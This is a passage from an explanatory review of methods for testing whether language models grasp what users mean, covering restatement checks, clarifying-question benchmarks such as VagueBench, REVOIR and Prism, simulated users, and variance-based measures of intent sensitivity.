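Search Arena's labels describe well what people use these systems for. Only 19.3 per cent of the prompts were factual lookups, the kind of question that many benchmarks consist of. But the categories are too broad to score understanding. A request to remove a blank page from a CV and a request to shorten the CV are both "guidance". If a user with a blank second page asked "How do I get rid of the second page of my CV?", a model could pick the correct category and still advise her to drop her old jobs. A finer list would distinguish the two requests,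 but annotators would then have to know which one she meant.

Miroyan and colleagues concede that "only the original user knows the hidden intent behind their prompt". Annotators who don't know the user must infer that intent from the words, as the model does, and annotators from another community may have even less information. If annotators and the model share a default reading, they will therefore score the model's interpretation as correct even when the user meant something else.

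Some datasets start with the intent, so nobody has to guess it afterwards. For one of IntentGrasp's sources, crowd workers paraphrased prepared outlines of conversations. This makes the label correct by design, but the workers may express an assigned need more plainly than people with a real problem would. Intent labels can also be derived from an answer. For questions about databases, Tack and colleagues took the structure of each intent directly from the gold query, the code that retrieves the answer. If whoever wrote the query took the question in its default sense, the label records that reading.

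Choosing the right label for an intent is also a different task from acting on that intent. Some of the models Kwon studied registered an intent without acting on it, so a multiple-choice test could credit them with understanding that doesn't benefit their users.

### An intent assembled from many people

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *COINBench*, study what consumers collectively want from a product. They reject a single gold sentence because no one sentence can summarise hundreds of conflicting comments. They gathered over 200,000 comments on more than 1,400 products, and GPT-4o arranged each product's comments into a five-level tree: how people use the product, which aspects they mention, how they feel about those aspects, how the product compares with rivals, and what they expect next. Points that come up often or attract many views and upvotes get more weight.

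The model under test reads the comments and writes a questionnaire about the product, with answer options. Software matches each question to points on the tree. The depth score at each level is the weight of the points the model covered, divided by the total weight at that level. A separate correctness score comes from checking the questionnaire against the original comments.

GPT-5.2 covered 23 per cent of the weight at the first level, 3 per cent at the fourth and none at the fifth, for an average of 11.6 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute such declines to weak reasoning about what a crowd implies without stating it. But human experts, who wrote 30 questionnaires, also reached only 1.8 per cent at the fifth level. Their overall average was 22.8 per cent, against 13.2 for GPT-5.2 on the same comparison. Since even experts score so low at the fifth level, a model's zero there is weak evidence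 about its understanding.

In another test, Li and colleagues gave models the tree, in effect the answer key, in place of the comments. GPT-5.2's average depth rose to only 20.8 per cent, while its correctness fell from 85.7 to 56.4. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to nuances that the tree leaves out. Whatever the cause, two scores for understanding the same comments moved in opposite directions, so at least one depends heavily on something other than understanding.

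Unlike a single label, COINBench can accommodate several intents at once. But it has no requester who could say whether the model understood them, and its weights favour popular concerns. If 10 of a product's 200 reviewers use it in an unusual way, a model can ignore all 10 with very little effect on its score.

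## What does asking the model to restate the request show?

A requester can write down what she means before anyone else interprets her words, which avoids relying on an annotator's guess. A *restatement check* compares her record with the model's own account of what she wants. Suppose the owner of the CV attaches her Word file, so that the model has evidence of the blank page. The check then has four steps:

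1. She records her intent where the model can't see it: "remove the empty page after my one-page CV".
2. She sends the request in her usual words: "How do I get rid of the second page of my CV?"
3. Before answering, the model states what it thinks she wants.
4. Someone compares that statement with her record.

If the model misunderstands the user and writes "You want to shorten your CV to one page", the mistake is visible before the model gives any advice, so a reader can notice it even if the advice is good.

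The user has to record what she wants before the model asks her anything, because a question can change what she wants. *Beyond Oracle Communication* includes a simulated shopper who asks for 22-inch natural hair extensions. When the assistant asks what she means by "natural hair", her intent changes, and she now wants uncoloured black hair to match her own. She later relaxes this requirement, and the benchmark scores the purchase against what she wants when she buys. Scoring the assistant's first interpretation would require a record of what she wanted before the question.

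### Three ways to score a restatement

The requester can accept the restatement or correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this procedure to answers instead of restatements, with an LLM simulating the requester. The LLM receives an ambiguous question and a note of what the user meant, then checks whether the assistant's answer fits. If it doesn't, the LLM can write a one-sentence correction that must not give the answer away. Real corrections often identify the part that the model missed. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes a student telling ChatGPT "no i mean without using boolean". The student had to read an unusable reply first, and a restatement could have exposed the error sooner.

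A grader can instead match the intent units in the restatement with those in the record and compute precision and recall, as with written intent labels. Hao and colleagues distinguish corresponding failures in replies, which may respond to things the user never wrote (low precision) or omit parts of her query (low recall).

The third method gives the restatement to a reader who hasn't seen the request and asks her to pick the true intent from several close decoys. For the CV, the decoys would include shortening it to one page and moving its second page to a separate file. Some correct picks will be lucky, so the score needs the same correction for chance as Cohen's kappa. If readers pick correctly for 70 of 100 restatements, with four options each, the corrected score is

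(0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60

A restatement such as "You need help with the second page of your CV" fits every option, so readers could only guess. But if the decoys all differ from the true intent in obvious ways, readers will pick the right option even from a poor restatement.

### Grounding and teach-back

The restatement check has roots in research on conversation. Around 1990 the psychologist Herbert Clark, with Edward Schaefer and Susan Brennan, described *grounding*, the process in which speaker and listener work together until both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. A listener who nods or says "uh-huh" signals understanding without showing what they understood. A paraphrase shows the listener's interpretation, so the speaker can correct it. Repeating the exact words helps when only the words matter, as with a phone number, but it leaves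 an ambiguous request ambiguous.

Medicine has a similar practice called *teach-back*. A clinician explains something and the patient repeats it in her own words (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020, *Teach-back*). The clinician clears up any misunderstanding and checks again until the patient has it right. As in the restatement check, the listener restates the message, and the person who knows what was meant judges the result.

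Clinicians need such a check because they often can't tell whether patients have understood them. In one study that Talevski and colleagues cite, 77 per cent of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57 per cent of the patients could recall it correctly. Patients are not always good judges of their own understanding either. In a randomised trial with emergency patients of limited health literacy, *The impact of teach-back on comprehension of discharge instructions and satisfaction* (2015), teach-back improved patients' comprehension of their discharge instructions, but not how well they felt they had understood them.

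Teach-back also changes the understanding that it checks. Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, studied 483 patients leaving a Dutch emergency department. After an ordinary discharge, 49.0 per cent had an incomplete understanding of at least one topic, such as their treatment or when to return. Among patients who had also done teach-back with a nurse, the figure was 11.9 per cent. When researchers phoned two to four days later, the figures were 53.1 per cent without teach-back and 34.1 per cent with it. Teach-back took an average of 1 minute 39 seconds. The study did not assign patients at random, and the nurses had just rehearsed with patients the same four topics the researchers then tested, which probably accounts for some of the immediate difference.

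Randomised trials also generally favour programmes that include teach-back, but they rarely isolate its effect. Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, reviewed nine trials with 1,299 participants. In one, by Carroll and colleagues (2024), 30.4 per cent of caregivers in the teach-back group made an error measuring a child's medicine at home, compared with 54.2 per cent after standard counselling. But the teach-back group also got picture-based instructions and a demonstration. Chen and colleagues (2018) added only teach-back to visual guidance on how much toothpaste to use, and found no significant further improvement.

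The gains may also fade. Talevski and colleagues judged teach-back effective in 19 of 20 studies, but in one of those studies, of people with diabetes, it improved immediate recall and made no difference two weeks later. Similarly, a model's correct restatement at the start of a conversation may have little influence several turns later.

### Can models name a person's true goals?

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether models could identify goals that a person had left out of her instructions. They generated 500 planning problems, 100 from each of five standard types, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. Each problem had two to six true goals, written in a formal notation where "on_b3_b4" means that block 3 sits on block 4. A robot had only some of these goals. The simulated human also held false beliefs about the starting situation, so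 her plan would work only in the world she imagined.

The model under test received the rules, both versions of the starting situation, the robot's incomplete goals and the human's plan. It then had to list everything she wanted. The plan was useful evidence because all her goals would be true at the end of it, but so would various side effects that she didn't care about. The strongest model overall, Qwen3.5-27B, produced these results:

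| Type of problem | All goals named (%) | Hidden goals named (%) | Lists with every goal and no extras (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 72 | 44 | 19 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 74 | 52 | 24 |
| Driverlog (delivering packages) | 82 | 66 | 39 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 88 | 75 | 52 |
| Satellite (taking images from space) | 74 | 55 | 12 |

The scores in the first column are inflated because a model gets credit for repeating the goals it was given. On average the robot had about two of four true goals, or two of five in Satellite, so a model that only repeated them would name about 50 per cent of all goals, or 40 per cent in Satellite. Gemma-4-26B scored 47 per cent on Satellite, not much more than repetition would earn, and named 30 per cent of the hidden goals. Sikes and Sreedharan suggest treating the score for hidden goals as more revealing.

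The first two columns measure recall, so long lists can also inflate both. Mistral-Small-24B named 63 per cent of all goals in Blocksworld, but 82 per cent of its lists included false goals and only 3 per cent were fully correct. Changing the wording of the instructions also reduced Qwen's score for hidden goals in Driverlog from 66 to 48 per cent.

No model asked a question unprompted. In a second experiment, the models had to ask questions, and another LLM that knew the true goals answered them. Averaged across the five types of problem, Gemma's score for hidden goals rose from 39 to 54 per cent, while Qwen's fell from 58 to 55. Gemma's gain is hard to interpret because the LLM playing the human often listed the goals outright. Many runs never finished, and Gemma and Qwen completed only about two-thirds of the Rovers problems. Since Sikes and Sreedharan chose the hidden goals at random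 and expressed them in code, the scores are weak evidence of how well these models would restate an ordinary request.

Tack and colleagues got much higher scores with requests in plain language. They asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current intent after each turn of a conversation about a school mathematics problem, and a separate judge compared each statement with the record. GPT 5.1 was right 98 per cent of the time when the user revealed two details, 96 per cent when the user revised two, and 82 per cent when the user switched tasks twice. These users stated every requirement at some point, so the model had to keep track of their intent but not infer anything left unsaid.

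### Four problems and their controls

A model can repeat a request without working out what it means. "You want to get rid of the second page of your CV" is accurate but doesn't show which reading the model has chosen. One control is to ban the request's key words, such as "get rid of" and "second page". The model can still use synonyms, as in "remove page two of your résumé", so the ban works best together with the decoy test. Another option is to score only what the user left unsaid, as Sikes and Sreedharan do with hidden goals.

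*Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) uses the opposite rule for a different purpose. An LLM rewrites a vague search query using only the query and the user's answers to clarifying questions. It can't see the true intent, must not add facts, and has to leave a detail vague if the user's answer was "unknown". This stops it from inventing requirements, but in the CV question it would also stop the model from mentioning that the second page is blank, because she never said so.

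Asking for a restatement may improve the answer, as teach-back improves patients' recall. The score would then be for a model that has to restate each request, which isn't how most people use one. To measure the effect, a tester can send each request in two conversations, one with a restatement and one without, and compare the answers. A third conversation, in which the model first writes something unrelated of the same length, would show whether any gain comes from restating the request or just from writing more before answering.

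Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Pope Catholic?*, found only a small benefit of this kind. They tested five open models on nonliteral remarks, such as irony and metaphor. On average, the models responded to the speaker's real meaning 50 to 55 per cent of the time, about chance level. Mistral-Instruct, a small model, reached 60 per cent when it first spelled out what the speaker meant. Newer models may behave differently.

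A model may also fail to act on a correct restatement. When Yerukola and colleagues gave Mistral-Instruct the speaker's true intention and the type of non-literal language, it responded appropriately only 75 per cent of the time. Tack and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT 5.5 on questions about databases. It scored 80 per cent when it received the whole question at once and 65 per cent when the user switched tasks during the conversation. Supplying a correct recap of the user's intent at every turn raised the second figure to 75 per cent. The remaining shortfall can't come from failing to identify the intent, because the recap stated it.

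The control is to check the answer separately against both the restatement and the requester's record. Suppose one model tells the CV owner, "Your CV fits on one page, and you want to remove the blank page after it", then advises her to cut her older jobs and narrow the margins. A second model says, "You'd like a tighter CV that fits on a single page", and gives the same advice.

| | Restatement matches her record | Answer follows the restatement | Answer serves her intent |
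|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Yes | No | No |
| Second model | No | Yes | No |

Both models write fluently but leave her with a blank page. The first would still pass a test that scores only the restatement, and the second would pass one that checks only whether the answer follows the restatement.

Finally, requesters may accept a paraphrase that is too vague to be useful. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) notes that paraphrases in supportive conversation often mirror the other person's message without adding information, as in "It sounds like you and your roommate are having conflict". Someone who wants advice on moving out could accept that paraphrase as easily as someone who wants to make peace.

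Testers can measure this leniency by slipping in some restatements that they know to be wrong or too vague. Let *A* be the share of the model's restatements that requesters accept, *a* the share of good restatements they accept, and *f* the share of planted bad ones they accept. The share of the model's restatements that are actually good is then

*r* = (*A* − *f*) / (*a* − *f*)

If requesters accept 80 per cent of the model's restatements, 95 per cent of good ones and 50 per cent of those with planted errors, *r* is 0.30 / 0.45, or 67 per cent. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the model's own. If they are easier to spot, requesters will look stricter than they are.

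### Working back from the answer

The check can also run in reverse. A reader who sees only the answer writes down the question it seems to address, and someone compares that question with the requester's record of what they meant. From advice on cutting old jobs and narrowing margins, almost any reader would reconstruct "How do I fit my CV on one page?" If the requester wanted something else, the mismatch is plain however good the advice is. This version tests the intent that the answer serves, and it can't change the model's behaviour because the model doesn't restate the request.

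Yerukola and colleagues used a similar method. For each remark, they prepared one reference reply to the speaker's true meaning and one to the literal meaning, and GPT-4 judged which the model's reply resembled more. When someone says she plans to read a million books this summer, "That sounds like a great plan" fits the exaggeration, while "That's quite an ambitious reading list" takes her literally. GPT-4 agreed with individual human annotators on 77 per cent of Mistral-Instruct's replies, and the annotators agreed with one another on 80 per cent. But GPT-4 also saw the context and the true meaning. In a stricter version, the judge would see only the reply and infer the meaning from it.

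Many replies open by repeating the question, which lets the reader copy it instead of inferring it, so testers should remove such openings first. Very short answers give the reader too little information. Nobody could tell from "$46.75 billion" alone that someone had asked about Meta's total operating income. A rambling answer may also be hard to trace back to its question even when the model understood the request, so the score partly depends on answer quality. To help separate misunderstanding from bad writing, testers can compare the reader's reconstruction of the question with the model's own restatement. If the restatement was right and the reader still can't tell what the answer is about, the problem is probably the writing.

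## What do clarifying questions show?

A restatement commits the model to one reading, which the requester can reject, while a clarifying question lets her choose between readings. For the CV question, a model might ask, "Is the second page blank, or does it have text on it?" The question shows that the model has identified two possible meanings, and her reply establishes which one she meant.

### Timing, targeting and uptake

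*Timing* means asking a clarifying question when a request needs one, and only then. Testers can measure it by how often the model asks about requests that need a question and how often it asks about requests that don't. A model that asks about every request gets a perfect score on the first measure and the worst possible score on the second.

*Targeting* means asking about the right uncertainty. Its score is the share of the model's questions whose answers would help distinguish between the remaining possible readings. "Which word processor do you use?" is a sensible question for the CV owner, but her answer wouldn't show which of the two readings she meant.

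*Uptake* is the model's use of the reply to its clarifying question. The score covers only conversations in which the requester supplied the missing information, and it is the share of those that end in an answer consistent with that information.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the next. If it asks only about the word processor, its timing is good but its targeting is poor. If it asks whether the page is blank, is told that it is, and still recommends cutting old jobs, only its uptake is at fault. In FinInteract, GPT-4o asked about nearly every item but seldom focused on the distinction that mattered, so counting its questions would have overstated how well it clarified.

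Targeting and uptake scores cover only conversations in which the model asks a clarifying question. A model could score perfectly on both by asking about only its four easiest requests, so the scores mean little without the number of conversations they are based on.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose 70 per cent of the people who send the CV question want to shorten their CV, and 30 per cent want to remove a blank page. A model that answers without asking does best to assume the user wants a shorter CV, and gives a useful answer 70 per cent of the time. Asking a question that establishes which of the two the user wants raises this to 100 per cent.

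Gain from asking = expected value after the reply − value of the best answer now = 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3

The question is worth asking only if the requester would rather stop to deal with it than accept a 30 per cent risk of a useless answer.

The gain from asking shrinks when the reply may not help. If half the requesters can't answer, the expected value after asking is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and the gain is 0.15. The gain grows with the harm a wrong guess can do. If the model edits the file itself, a wrong guess could delete part of someone's work history, which might count as −2. Acting at once is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1, and the gain from asking rises to 0.9 if every requester can answer.

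Requesters can also correct a wrong answer afterwards. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, replying to a question subtracts 0.1, and correcting an answer subtracts 0.2. Asking everyone yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Answering first yields 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94, because only 30 per cent of people have to make a correction. But if only half of them notice the mistake, answering first yields 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.82, and asking is better. The CV owner would notice at once that she had the wrong advice, but someone who received the wrong figure for Meta's operating income might not.

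A model may recognise both readings of a request and still not ask which was meant, because it has good reason to answer the likelier one. A model that missed the second reading would give the same reply. To judge fairly whether a model asks at the right times, a tester needs some estimate of how common each reading is and how much a question burdens the user.

### An agent that estimates the gain

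*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, from September 2026, turns this calculation into a procedure called REVOIR. An LLM proposes five intents that could lie behind an ambiguous question and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR drafts an answer and estimates how well it would serve each intent. It also drafts five clarifying questions, simulates how a user with each intent would reply, and estimates how good its answer would be after that reply. It asks the best question only if doing so has a higher expected value than answering now, after subtracting a penalty for asking.

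A common alternative is for the model to keep asking questions until it is fairly certain what the user meant. This can lead to unnecessary questions, because some uncertainties don't affect the answer. For example, the steps for removing the blank page from the CV are the same whether its owner is applying for a job in Leeds or Bristol.

The researchers compared the two rules using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on ambiguous general-knowledge questions, and scored the answers from 0 to 1. Answering immediately scored 0.495. REVOIR scored 0.537 with an average of 1.9 questions, and at best 0.553 with 5.6. The rule aimed at certainty used up to 9.1 questions and never reached 0.54. These gains are modest, but even a model given the correct answer to rephrase scored only 0.619. Taking a majority vote among 20 sampled decisions scored 0.564, higher than REVOIR, but used over three times as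 much text.

When users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR relied on those corrections. With its largest word allowance, it went from 5.6 questions per conversation to 2.6, plus 1.3 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. However, its measure of the burden on users is crude. It counts a message as a burden only if the message exceeds a set number of words, so a short question adds no burden, however unwelcome the interruption.

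A tester shouldn't treat every missing clarifying question as a fault, because a direct answer can sometimes work better. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did better by answering directly than by using any of the interactive methods. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it named actors from five film and television versions. It helped that the scoring did not penalise length. Still, answering the CV question with "If the page is blank, do this; if it has text, do that" would serve everyone who sends it, though they would have a little more to read.

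### VagueBench

VagueBench, from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, November 2026), has measures that correspond roughly to all three scores. Zhang, Bao and colleagues started with over 100,000 queries to a commercial AI assistant and kept 4,930 that stated a complete need. These "seeds" contain on average 1.4 goals and 4.6 details, and each goal and each detail is an intent unit.

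The researchers then made each seed vaguer in two stages. One seed is a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The *intent-vague* version, "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications", leaves out the goal of summarising. The *fully vague* version, "Help me work on this article", also leaves out the details. On average, intent-vague queries keep 77 per cent of the units and fully vague ones keep 19 per cent. Since the researchers know what they removed, they can check what a model recovers.

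LLMs identified the units in the seeds. Two graduate students did the same for 50 queries. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.87 and with the model at 0.83 and 0.81, which is good evidence that the lists of units are sound.

Establishing whether a missing unit justifies a question is harder. The students judged that at least 96 per cent of the intent-vague queries and all the fully vague ones needed a question, but they could see the complete query, and knowing what is missing makes a question look more necessary. Without that knowledge, many people would guess that "five bullet points" on an article means a summary. VagueBench counts asking as correct for every vague query, without estimating how much the user's reply would improve the answer.

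The test uses 250 seeds and both vague versions of each. A simulated user answers the model's questions for up to ten rounds. Coverage is the F1 score between the units reflected in the final answer and those in the original query.

| Model | Asked, intent-vague (%) | Asked, fully vague (%) | Asked, complete (%) | Coverage, fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 10.8 | – | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8 | 8.4 | – | 0.52 |
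| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 | 3.6 | – | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with a prompt to ask | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained to ask | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 | 0.67 |

The untrained models all rarely asked clarifying questions. Because a prompt raised Qwen's rate so much, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and that its earlier training had suppressed it. But the prompted model asked for clarification on 42.8 per cent of the complete queries, a higher rate than on the intent-vague ones, so the prompt made it ask more often without making it much better at judging when to ask. Their own training method, DialogGRPO, improved that judgement on these queries, but the trained model asked for clarification on only 16.3 per cent of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions.

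VagueBench measures how well questions are targeted by counting the hidden units recovered per round of questions. On intent-vague queries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered 0.08 units per round, so it seldom asked about the missing goal. GPT-5.4 recovered 0.06, and the trained Qwen recovered 0.76. The Claude figure comes from only 22 conversations, and the GPT-5.4 figure from four. Counting by round also favours a model that asks several questions in one message, because the simulated user answers them all.

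Coverage is a weak measure of uptake. After training, Qwen's coverage on intent-vague queries rose from 0.49 to 0.64, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the questions. But it also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete queries, where the model hardly ever asked anything, so the training evidently improved its answers in general. The gain was clearly larger only on fully vague queries, where it was 0.29. A cleaner uptake score would count the units that the user disclosed in reply and that the final answer respects.

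### Questions in the right order

Some questions make sense only after the user has answered others. A travel assistant should settle the destination before it offers activities, or it may suggest diving somewhere the user doesn't plan to visit. In *Prism*, Liao, Liao and Zhao (2026) train small models to ask independent questions together in one table and leave dependent ones for the next round.

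The test of Prism used IN3, a collection of vague instructions with notes on the missing details. IN3 has 108 test items, 95 of which involve questions that depend on one another. Twenty graduate students outlined what they wanted, then replied to the questions. On the 95 items, the best version of Prism covered 62.4 per cent of the missing details with its questions, 10.8 per cent of which came too early. An older method that mostly asks one question at a time covered 48.7 per cent, and 36.4 per cent of its questions came too early. Prism took 1.5 rounds compared with 5.6 for the older method, but it asked about three times as many questions in each round, so the total fell only from roughly seven questions to five.

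These figures describe the questions but don't show whether the model used the answers. In a separate experiment, a software agent carried out 100 tasks from IN3 and two similar collections after the clarifying conversation. On the complex tasks, GPT-4 judged 47.6 per cent of the results fully faithful to the clarified intent, compared with 40.0 per cent when the agent worked from the original instruction alone. When Liao and colleagues repeated this with a different base model, users' answers to several rounds of questions brought no visible benefit. The older clarifying method scored 38.2 per cent, and the original instruction alone scored 39.7 per cent.

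### Simulated users and real ones

Most of these tests use an LLM in place of a real user. VagueBench's simulated user has a script that lists the hidden units, each with trigger words and a reply. If a question matches the trigger words, the simulated user gives that reply. Otherwise it says something like "you decide for me". It never loses patience or answers only half of what the model asked. Zhang and colleagues concede that the gains they report are probably an upper limit.

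A simulated user may also share the model's habits of language. An LLM called GLM-5.1 wrote the practice questions that the trained Qwen learned from, and it also plays the user who decides whether a question matches the script. It will usually accept a question written in its own style. A person might find "Do you have any constraints on scope or format?" baffling and reply with something irrelevant, or close the window.

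REVOIR's developers instead checked how well their simulated user decides whether an answer is good enough. People read 89 finished conversations as if they had asked the original question, and agreed with the simulated user on 72 of them, or 81 per cent. Because both accepted most answers, they would have agreed on 70 per cent by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at only 0.37. People agreed with only 8 of the simulated user's 18 rejections. In six of the other ten, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with the background information, which suggests that the readers had missed the conflict. The check did not cover whether people would have understood the model's questions.

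Comparisons with live users have found larger differences. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and gave complete information too early, which made the agent's job easier. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. On the part that covers clarification, the human level was 88.0, GPT-5-mini scored 83.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.6.

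Simulators can also differ from real users in how they react to what the assistant says. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined real conversations and found that people pushed back 20.5 per cent of the time after the assistant challenged their position and 8.2 per cent of the time after it endorsed it. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1 per cent of the time in both cases. After a challenge, it often restated its request with "I meant …", which gave the assistant a clarification it hadn't asked for. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude-based ones behaved much more like real users, so testers need to check the particular simulator they use.

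A check on a simulated user also has to compare it with real users. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a test of clarification in software development, gives its simulated users personas drawn from real interactions. Two annotators judged blind whether the personas behaved distinctly. Their judgments can confirm that the personas differ from one another, but not that any of them behaves like a real developer.

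A simulator may represent one group of users well and another badly. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 retail tasks to participants in four countries, with GPT-4o as the agent. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4 per cent with Black speakers of African American English (AAE). The researchers also compared the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users at each level of difficulty. The average gap was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 for AAE speakers.

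Some of this gap is a statistical effect. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each, so a task that failed all five through bad luck would tend to succeed more often with any user. This affects both groups, so it doesn't explain why the simulator was less accurate for AAE speakers. A test that relied on the simulator alone would have missed the 11-point difference in success.

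### Equal success, unequal effort

Even when the users are real, the final success rate can hide a difference between groups. Suppose a model eventually gives the right answer to 90 of 100 people in group A and 90 of 100 in group B. It asks 20 people in group A one question each, and 60 people in group B two questions each. At half a minute per question, group A spends ten minutes answering its 20 questions, and group B spends an hour answering its 120.

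One way to expose this is to subtract a charge for each question and correction, as REVOIR's developers do in some comparisons. With a charge of 0.1, group A scores 0.90 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.88, and group B scores 0.90 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.78. Since the size of the charge is a matter of judgment, testers should also report the raw figures for each group:

- questions and corrections per request
- words the requester has to type after her first message
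- time until she has a satisfactory answer
- the share of people who get one without any question
- the share who give up

The last figure matters because a tester who counts only finished conversations would leave out the people who quit because of the questions. Group B's success rate could then rise even as its treatment got worse. Time matters because someone writing in a second language may take longer to answer the same question. Zhou and colleagues also asked participants to rate the number of questions and the effort of answering, which can reveal a burden that counting the questions would miss.

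Testers can check whether the extra questions were necessary by giving both groups the same intents, letting people express them in their own words, and comparing how often the model asks when the wording already makes the intent clear. Measures of effort need careful design too. Liao and colleagues found that people finished 34.8 per cent faster with Prism than with the one-question-at-a-time method, and showed less brain activity. But participants appear to have used Prism first, then the other systems in a fixed order, so fatigue may account for some of the higher brain activity with the other systems.

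A model can also ask one group too few questions. In the earlier example of an ambiguous question, 80 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B meant the default reading, so the gain from a decisive question is 0.2 for group A and 0.5 for group B. If group A makes up 90 per cent of users, the average gain is 0.23. A model that sets the burden of asking at 0.25 will never ask, and half of group B will get an answer to a question they didn't mean. The calculation is correct for the average user, so testers will see the error only if they calculate the gain for each group.

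## Can understanding be inferred from how answers change with wording?

Kunievsky and Evans define a model as understanding users if its answers stay the same when only the wording of a request changes and differ when the intent changes. Their proposed measure only requires the tester to know which requests share an intent. Users don't have to spend effort answering clarifying questions, and the tester doesn't need a record of what each user meant, as checking a restatement would require.

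Kunievsky and Evans give the example of a traveller who wants to reach Terminal B quickly. She might ask for the fastest way, or she might say that her flight is about to board and ask about a shortcut. Both requests should get the same answer, but a question about how crowded the terminal is should get a different one.

A model may answer the same request differently each time, so the definition applies to the distribution of its replies, meaning which answers it gives and how often. The strict version requires two wordings of one intent to produce identical distributions, so a model that wrote "3" more often for one wording and "three" more often for the other would fail. A relaxed version therefore compares only the values an evaluator assigns to the replies.

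### Splitting the variation into three parts

Suppose a tester asks a model how many minutes it takes to reach Terminal B by shuttle and, in a separate question, how many it takes on foot. She words each question two ways and sends each wording twice.

| Intent | Wording | Replies (minutes) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By shuttle | "How long is the shuttle ride to Terminal B?" | 5, 11 | 8 |
| By shuttle | "How many minutes to B if I take the shuttle?" | 13, 19 | 16 |
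| On foot | "How long is the walk to Terminal B?" | 25, 31 | 28 |
| On foot | "How many minutes to B if I walk?" | 33, 39 | 36 |

The overall average is 22 minutes, and the variance of the replies (their average squared distance from 22) is 125. It has three sources:

- The averages for the two intents, 12 and 32, each lie 10 minutes from the overall average, which contributes 10² = 100.
- The average for each wording lies 4 minutes from the average for its intent, which contributes 4² = 16.
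- Each reply lies 3 minutes from the average for its wording, which contributes 3² = 9.

Kunievsky and Evans divide each part by the total and call the shares *intent sensitivity* (IS), *articulation sensitivity* (AS) and *model uncertainty* (MU). The three always sum to one.

IS = 100/125 = 0.800

AS = 16/125 = 0.128

MU = 9/125 = 0.072

A model that understands its users should have a high IS and an AS near zero. The right level of MU depends on the question, since varied answers suit "Tell me a random joke" but not "What is 1+1?"

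Two further scores summarise the shares. The *meaningful variability share* (MVS) is intent's share of the variation due to either intent or wording. The *intent comprehension index* (ICI) is the harmonic mean of MVS and IS, so it is high only if both are.

MVS = IS / (IS + AS)

ICI = 2 × MVS × IS / (MVS + IS)

The Terminal B model scores 0.86 on MVS and 0.83 on ICI. Gemma 27B does much worse in one of Kunievsky and Evans's own examples, where it estimates how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends on various activities. For event coordination, some wordings produced answers around 40 hours, others 60 to 80, and others well over 100. The shares for this question were IS 0.163, AS 0.693 and MU 0.144.

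MVS = 0.163 / (0.163 + 0.693) = 0.1904

ICI = 2 × 0.1904 × 0.163 / (0.1904 + 0.163) = 0.176

Because the shares sum to one, the index simplifies to 2 × IS / (2 − MU), which shows that it penalises sensitivity to wording only lightly. A model with an IS of 0.5 scores 0.50 if wording causes all the remaining variation, and 0.67 if all of it is random. AS itself is therefore more informative for anyone worried about users who word things differently.

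### The experiment

Kunievsky and Evans used questions that call for an estimate, such as how much fibre a serving of some food contains. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and 12 ways to complete each one, such as oatmeal, almonds or avocado, with each completion counted as a separate intent. The paper's main text gives a total of 24 questions, but its appendix gives 24 for each of five areas (transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning). Only the appendix's total of 120 fits the count of replies.

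GPT-4.1 reworded each question by translating it through two other languages and back into English. At least one was Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, which differ greatly from English in structure. GPT-4.1 then checked that the meaning had not changed. From 500 rewordings of each question, the researchers kept the ten that differed most from one another. They sent every combination of intent and wording 25 times to five models and collected 1.77 million replies.

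Averages of 25 replies differ somewhat by chance even when wording has no effect, which would inflate AS. The researchers therefore estimated the shares with a statistical model that accounts for this chance variation.

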